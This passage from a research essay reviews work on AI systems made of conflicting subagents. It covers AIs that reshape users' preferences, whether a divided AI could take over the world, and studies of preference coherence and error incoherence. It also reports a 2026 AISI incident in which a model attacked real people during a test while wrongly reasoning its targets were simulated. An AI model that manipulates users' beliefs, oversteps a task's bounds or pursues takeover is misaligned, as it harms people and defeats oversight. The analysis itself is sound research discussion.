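Another possibility is to ask people how they would like their conflicts settled. Kulveit and Hadshar reply that people have conflicting preferences about this too, and that there may be many stable ways of resolving them. Charlie Steiner argued in a comment that many of the stable outcomes are good, and that people need only a process of reasoning that they trust by their own standards. Kulveit answered that the danger is in starting a process that nobody understands. Kulveit might accept letting humans deliberate for thousands of years, but would not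 trust a series of language models to do the same.

Sotala also commented on the post to clarify the problem. He wrote that becoming less conflicted is generally very good for a person, but that this is separate from the post's question, which is what an AI should do for people who are still conflicted. Integration, the remedy for inner conflict in Sotala's own series, does not answer that question.

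In the longer term, Kulveit hopes for a mathematical theory of agents made of other agents, as companies are made of departments and departments of people. *Hierarchical Agency* (Kulveit, 2024) sets out the idea in a conversation with Claude, Anthropic's language model. The theory should use the same kind of mathematical object for the whole and its parts, so that a group of agents is also an agent rather than something else, such as a contract. It should be able to describe real conflicts between levels, including cases where the whole gains power at the expense of its parts, and it should represent goals and beliefs as well as actions.

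Kulveit compares the present situation to the time before game theory, when people knew much about conflict and cooperation from war, gambling and board games but had no common mathematics for it. Ideally, the new theory could express what it means for a whole to be kind to its parts. Some people suppress many of their own motives, which Kulveit calls an "internal dictatorship", while Kulveit tries to have desires that "trust the whole". A definition of that difference would help with the 2021 proposal, which cannot distinguish a subagent that has come to agree from one that the others have silenced.

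No such theory exists yet, and few people are working on one. *Aligning what?*, an entry in an online review of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of five to ten full-time researchers work on the wider agenda.

One commenter on *Hierarchical Agency* asked whether the key question was still whether the agent at the top of the hierarchy is aligned. Kulveit replied that the whole is not necessarily more powerful than its parts, and gave the example of a university's Tea Appreciation Society, which is an agent of a sort but weak compared with its members. Kulveit also assumed that a human mind can reasonably be modelled as a composite. The commenter, apparently a neuroscientist, rejected this, writing that one can describe a mind that way, "but it's not doing much useful work". The commenter added that the idea has been familiar since Marvin Minsky and is far more popular with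 computer scientists than with neuroscientists.

Kulveit's best defence is in the post itself, which counts something as an agent if treating it as one helps to predict what it does. Settling the dispute by that standard would take predictive results, and neither side offered any. But the objection is much weaker against the self-unalignment problem, which requires only conflicting motives and some process that turns them into action. Even if a person is one agent switching between competing goals, an AI still has to decide whether to serve the currently dominant goal or the others.

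### Changing the person

The AI in the 2021 post serves people as they are, but also gently guides them towards insights that dissolve harmful beliefs. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies AIs that can affect what people want. Carroll later described the work, in a comment on *The self-unalignment problem*, as a way of formalising part of that problem.

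Ordinary models of an AI's task contain one fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues let the reward function depend on the person's "cognitive state", θ, which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions. The AI's actions can change this state, and each version of the person can score the same event differently.

In their main example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Bob doesn't want to see them and scores the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores every later exposure at +100. An AI that adds up Bob's scores as he gives them has a positive total by the third exposure, so with a long enough future it will always convert him. The original Bob would want the AI never to show him the theories, even if he were to become a conspiracy theorist, while the converted Bob would want it always to show them, so no course of action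 is best for both.

Carroll and colleagues then compare eight definitions of what an aligned AI should aim for:

| What the AI tries to achieve | Main problem |
|---|---|
| The best total, with each moment scored by the person at that moment | Rewards the AI for making people easier to please |
| The best total, as scored by the person at the end | Ignores the person's earlier objections |
| The best total, as scored by the person at the start | Locks in the starting preferences and can leave the person miserable later |
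| The best total, as scored by the person they would have become without the AI | Gives up on helping people improve beyond that, and can still cause unwanted influence |
| The best total, moment by moment, without influencing the person's preferences | Often leaves the AI nothing useful to do |
| The best next moment only | Still allows clickbait, and makes the AI less capable |
| The best total, according to one set of preferences chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it, and the AI may still push the person away from it |
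| The best plan that every possible version of the person likes at least as well as inaction | Often only inaction qualifies |

Every definition either permits influence that people would object to or makes the AI too cautious to be much use. Two of these failures apply to a therapy chatbot. If developers train it on the present preferences of someone who endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, it may encourage those patterns, even if the person would later have questioned them. If it instead aims for the person's approval at the end, it can get that approval by any means that works. Carroll and colleagues liken this to the usual way of training chatbots, in which people compare answers after reading them. That training can reward flattery or hiding information.

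The last definition in the table, which they call unambiguous desirability, resembles moridinamael's endorsement test but is much stricter. The endorsement test requires the person's approval before and after the change. Unambiguous desirability requires approval from every version of the person that the AI could bring about, including versions that never come to exist. In Bob's case, this gives a veto to the conspiracy theorist he could become, even though the AI does not intend to make him one. The endorsement test avoids the paralysis such vetoes cause, and it protects Bob because he objects at the start. But moridinamael adds that the AI should consider what the person would say if they knew what it knows, which moves the test towards choosing one set of preferences as correct.

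The mathematics also cannot show which kinds of guidance are acceptable. Carroll and colleagues point out that the numbers in Bob's case can also fit a case where the influence seems welcome, such as treatment for a phobia of dogs. To tell the two cases apart, the AI needs to know something about dogs and conspiracy theories that does not appear in anyone's scores.

Small nudges are less alarming than a laser, but they take time, so the AI has to plan far ahead, and Carroll and colleagues show that longer planning makes more kinds of influence possible. For a simple class of cases, they prove that an AI that adds up scores as they come will always choose to change a person if it plans far enough ahead and the changed person would give sufficiently higher scores on average than the unchanged person ever could. Short planning is also dangerous, because an AI that looks only one step ahead will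 offer clickbait and does not account for the loss of trust that follows.

Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic because people often help one another in acceptable ways without a theory of whose preferences count. This is a fair point, but it supports help given openly more than it supports the guidance in the 2021 post. Someone whose friend urges them to see a therapist knows what the friend is trying to do and can argue back, but the AI in the post does not disclose its aim.

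## Whether an AI made of subagents would be safer, 2023 to 2026

An advanced AI might also have parts that want different things. Some people argue that any sufficiently complex system, whether a person, a society or an AI, has too much internal conflict to pursue a single goal. If so, there is less reason to fear that one AI will rapidly improve itself and take over the world to pursue one goal, such as making paperclips. Sotala answered this argument in a Facebook conversation and published an expanded version of the answer on LessWrong on 11 December 2023.

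### Sotala's answer

Sotala accepts that inner conflict is an obstacle, but points out that people and organisations still act largely as if they had unified goals, even if they often act against those goals. Some people are much more unified than others. Trauma tends to divide a person, while therapy and some kinds of meditation can make a person more unified, and someone designing a mind could build in mechanisms that do the same.

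Much human inconsistency may have social causes that don't necessarily apply to an AI. If other people punish a belief, a person can benefit from hiding it while keeping the desire to express it whenever that seems safe, which looks like two subagents in conflict. An AI that developers optimise for one goal might have no such incentive, but one that develops in a simulated society might have almost as strong an incentive as a person. Sotala suggests that ChatGPT's training may also encourage inconsistency, because it rewards answers that a typical liberal Westerner would accept, even when the answers contradict each other.

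Other parts of the post suggest that an AI would have trouble staying unified anyway. A mind has to set how much priority each subagent gets in each situation. In people, evolution found these settings by trial and error. That process continues, and many people develop serious mental illnesses or die young from avoidable mistakes. Sotala doubts that anyone could calculate the right settings in advance, because they depend on the environment. For example, an obsession with programming can become a career, while an equally strong obsession with something that earns no money can do harm. Developers could tune an AI in a simulation, but this may not help much if the simulation differs from the real world.

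Parts of a mind also pursue proxies, things that usually accompany what matters but can occur without it. Controlling one's surroundings is useful, so people have a drive to feel in control. Some satisfy it with games or cigarettes, which give them no more actual control. Sotala thinks an AI is much more likely to have this problem than to derive all its behaviour from one goal.

Some of these failures would be hard for the AI itself to correct. Suppose that an AI planning to take over the world gives most of its priority to a subsystem that works on nanotechnology, and that subsystem keeps working on theoretical details long after they have stopped being useful. If the other subsystems cannot change how the AI assigns priority, the nanotechnology subsystem stays in charge even when all the others detect the waste. If they can, each has an incentive to put itself in charge permanently.

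Sotala therefore thinks that the first superintelligent AI will probably be too internally misaligned to do anything as complex as taking over the world. But this may not help much, because AIs can become far more internally aligned than humans ever can. With different developers building their own AIs, one of those AIs will eventually become that aligned.

The second conclusion depends heavily on the number of attempts. Suppose, for illustration, that each new superintelligent AI has a 5% chance of being unified enough to take over. The first would very likely fail, but the chance that at least one of fifty would succeed is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. This assumes that the attempts are independent and that nobody reacts to the failures. A failed takeover might alarm governments enough to stop further attempts, so a divided first AI could help more than Sotala expects, though it could also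 do great damage while failing.

### Would training merge the parts?

One reader agreed that a powerful AI would probably begin with many subagents, but thought they might "cohere" under enough training, perhaps because the subagent with the most stable goals would win. Sotala expected training could remove outright contradictions, but saw no realistic way for a mind to stop having subagents. The subsystem that works out how to build nanotechnology may overlap with the one that reasons about people, but keeping them specialised is more efficient.

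Sotala also pointed to physical limits. According to one hypothesis, people need time for unfamiliar decisions because the relevant memories are stored in different brain networks, which must take turns sending information through a few narrow channels. A digital processor can also handle only a limited amount of information at once, so a mind with many memories would work better if it ran many processes in parallel.

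The reader then asked how this differed from a single agent with tools. A biologist who uses AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, does not gain a second subagent. Similarly, an AI might have one central planner that holds the goal and hands out tasks so small that the subsystems need no long-term aims. The reader granted that this design might be less capable than one with independent parts, but thought it might pursue a stable goal more consistently.

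This is a good reply to the argument from physical limits. Specialisation and narrow channels explain why parts of a mind would have different information, but an AI made of subagents is supposed to be safer because its parts have different goals. A company's accountants and designers know different things and can still work towards the same goal. Sotala's point about proxies better explains conflicting goals. If training rewards a subsystem for an intermediate result, the subsystem may come to pursue that result for its own sake, though how often this happens would depend on the training.

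Another comment concerned AIs built from language models, which learn by predicting human text. This first stage of training lets a model imitate a huge range of characters, and later training only partly confines it to the role of a helpful assistant. The commenter concluded that developers could not yet make a language model as consistent as most people. If so, AIs could become more unified than any human, as Sotala expected, only through better training or a different design.

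Another commenter thought the whole argument rested on a misunderstanding of the danger. An AI could be dangerous without maximising anything, if it pursued a bad goal more competently than humans. Developers will build AIs that work, so relying on inner conflict means hoping that the competing goals will cancel out in just the right way. Sotala agreed that inner conflict would not remove the risk, but read the original argument more narrowly, as directed at the scenario of a sudden takeover by a single supremely capable AI. On that reading, minds in general are not agentic enough to exert great power reliably, and those that seem to have done so were mostly lucky or relied on cultural know-how that would fail in a new situation. AIs could still become more competent than people, and some could also get lucky.

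### Consistent preferences and inconsistent mistakes

Two later studies of language models seem to disagree about whether AIs become more unified as they become more capable. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's preferences fit a single utility function. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs of these outcomes, repeating the questions and swapping the order to estimate the probability of each choice.

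In their analysis, the utility of an outcome x varies around an average μ(x) with variance σ²(x). The probability that the model chooses x over y is then:

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If both variances are 1 and x is one unit better than y on average, the model should choose x about 76% of the time.

This formula predicted the choices of larger models more accurately. Larger models also had fewer cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models produced one in fewer than 1%. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting in a particular museum the model would save from a fire, the largest models gave the answer with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. The consistent preferences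 were not always good. For example, the choices of OpenAI's GPT-4o implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, although it may deny having such preferences when asked directly.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied mistakes instead. They gave models the same task many times, usually at least 30, and divided the error into two parts. Bias is the part that repeats from one attempt to the next, and variance is the part that changes:

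error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance / error

An error-incoherence of 0 means that the model always fails in the same way, and 1 means that its failures have no consistent direction. A model can therefore make fewer mistakes and still be more incoherent, as these invented numbers show:

| | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 8 | 2 | 10 | 20% |
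| Stronger model | 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| Average of 32 answers from the stronger model | 1 | 0.03 | 1.03 | 3% |

The tasks included science questions, programming problems and questions about AI risk. On all of them, errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This was only partly because longer tasks tend to be harder. When Hägele and colleagues compared attempts at the same question, the longer ones were considerably more incoherent, though about equally accurate. Larger models' errors were more coherent on easy questions but tended to be less coherent on the hardest ones, though this last trend was noisy.

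In another experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As model size increased, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests that the models learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently. They conclude that failures of advanced AIs on complex tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

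The two studies can both be right, because they measure different things. Mazeika and colleagues asked for single choices with no correct answer, and averaged the answers to repeated questions before checking whether the choices fitted one ranking. Hägele and colleagues used tasks with a correct answer and measured how much the mistakes varied between attempts. Someone may spend ten years wanting to finish a novel and still abandon each draft for a different reason. A language model could likewise have stable preferences but be unable to carry out a long plan.

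Neither measure detects subagents. A parliament with a stable majority would have consistent preferences by the first measure, even if its members disagreed strongly. A single agent that makes occasional random errors would look divided by the second measure, because such errors also count as variance. Low variance does not prove that a model has a goal either, because a model that always gives the same wrong date also has low variance.

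This gives some support to both of Sotala's conclusions. Long plans give an AI many chances to go wrong, which makes it more plausible that the first attempt at a takeover would fail. But developers may be able to reduce the variance. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several answers from one model, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same. Averaging is harder with actions, since an AI usually cannot undo them and try again. Hägele and colleagues also warn that their tasks had well-specified goals. If developers train an AI on the wrong goal, bias could come to dominate as the AI improves. The frontier models they tested date from 2025, and much more capable ones existed by late 2026.

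### Several voices in one model

More direct evidence about parts comes from reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. Kim, Lai and colleagues (*Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, 2026) gave 8,262 problems to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to ordinary models built on the same base models. They used another language model to judge the written reasoning.

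After adjusting for length, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was about 35 percentage points more likely than its counterpart's to contain questions followed by answers, and 21 points more likely to shift perspective. For QwQ-32B the differences were 46 and 38 points. Direct conflict between viewpoints was significantly more likely only in QwQ-32B, by 29 points. When DeepSeek-R1 rewrote a sentence, the judge found seven perspectives, including one for livelier wording and one against adding new ideas, but it found only one in the ordinary model's attempt.

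Kim and colleagues then found a pattern of activity inside a smaller version of DeepSeek-R1 that appears with expressions of surprise, such as "Oh!", in conversation. They strengthened it while the model played Countdown, a game of using arithmetic to combine given numbers into a target. Accuracy on 1,024 problems rose from 27.1% to 54.8%. Pushing the activity the other way reduced accuracy to 23.8%. In separate experiments, models became more conversational during training that rewarded only correct answers in the right format.

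This suggests that training on one objective does not necessarily merge everything into a single voice. The internal debate also seems to make the model better at its task, so dividing an AI into subagents may not make it weak.

But a voice in written reasoning may not be a subagent. Kim and colleagues tested their judge on transcripts of human debates with the names removed, and it assigned 82% of the words to the right person when there were two speakers and 69% when there were four. So it can separate real speakers, but it might also find several speakers in text by one writer who keeps changing their mind. The intervention also made the model check its work more often, which accounts for part of the improvement. No experiment showed that a voice had goals of its own that lasted beyond the problem.

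Evans and Agüera y Arcas, who also worked on the study of reasoning models, draw a much larger conclusion with Bratton in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026). The three consider the idea of a single "titanic mind" almost certainly wrong, and expect intelligence to grow like a city, through many people and AIs working together. An agent facing a hard problem could copy itself, give the copies different tasks and combine their results. They want society to control such systems through institutions with defined roles, like courts and markets. For example, a labour department's AI might audit a company's hiring algorithm.

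Such institutions could be useful, but having many parts does not make a system safe. Evans and colleagues themselves compare groups of agents to corporations and states, which can act in ways that no member fully controls. States have conquered their neighbours despite fierce internal disagreements.

### Teams of agents and what counts as one AI

By September 2026, AI agents were cooperating on a large scale. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how about 10,000 agents exchanged 2.7 million messages and solved one of the most famous problems in mathematics in 88 hours. The problem asks whether the equations of fluid motion always give finite speeds when the motion starts smoothly. The agents proved that speeds can grow without limit under a smooth outside force. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* reports the company's estimate that a similar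 effort would cost a customer $15 million. It also reports a dispute over credit with a mathematician working on the same problem. Neither source explains the result in terms of subagents.

The project shows that a system with thousands of parts can pursue one goal effectively. OpenAI gave some groups versions of the problem that called for a proof and others versions that called for a disproof, and these opposite aims did not obstruct the project. However, people handled much of what Sotala expected to be difficult. After about 100 agents solved a related problem, OpenAI's staff moved agents to Navier–Stokes from other problems, and later passed the most useful ideas between groups. A group absorbed in a dead end could not have kept the whole project's resources, whereas the nanotechnology subsystem in Sotala's example did keep the whole system's. The agents could also check a proof by computer,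 but an AI trying to take over the world would have no comparable way to settle disagreements about its plans.

It is also unclear whether the team was one AI or 10,000. Pando, an aspen grove in Utah, presents the same difficulty. It looks like about 47,000 trees, but they are genetically identical and share one root system. "One AI" might mean a trained model, a single running copy, the character it plays or a group of copies. OpenAI's agents all ran on one internal model, which the company replaced with a further-trained version partway through.

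The choice matters when people rely on several AIs to check one another. Copies of a model can catch each other's random mistakes, but they may share any bias that came from training. If that bias were a harmful goal, a team of copies that voted before acting might pursue it more reliably than any one copy would alone. According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents may eventually interact with each other more than people interact with people or agents, and what this will look like is still very uncertain.

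### An AI that acts against its own answers

An AI can also be both inconsistent and dangerous. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the cybersecurity abilities of several models. AISI (2026) recounts in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* that Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. The attempt caused no real-world harm.

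The institute's researchers then replayed the situation in simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that the model often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. During the task it frequently reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though the problem was especially prominent in Mythos 5.

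Neither AISI publication attributes this behaviour to subagents. It could be described in terms of two subagents, one that understands the harm and another that wants to finish the task, and Sotala's 2019 account also included subagents that keep inconvenient facts from being examined. A simpler explanation may be that a direct question about harm prompts the model to process information that it neglects during a long task, or that training rewarded finishing tasks more strongly than acting on such concerns.

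Whichever of these explanations is right, the inconsistency did not prevent the attacks. It also makes oversight harder, because a model's sensible answer to a question about harm is poor evidence of what it will do. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.

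All this evidence comes from language models, and other kinds of AI might be more unified. In 2025, Sotala commented on *Foom & Doom 1*, a post by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes about the possibility that a small group could suddenly build a very powerful, brain-like AI. Sotala found Byrnes "obviously correct" and admitted to having been "lulled into a false sense of safety with the way LLMs are". Discussion had focused so much on AIs descended from language models that Sotala had stopped thinking about other kinds, which might learn from far less data, as the human brain does. Such an AI would not necessarily begin by imitating thousands of different characters, so it might lack one of the main sources of inconsistency in language models.
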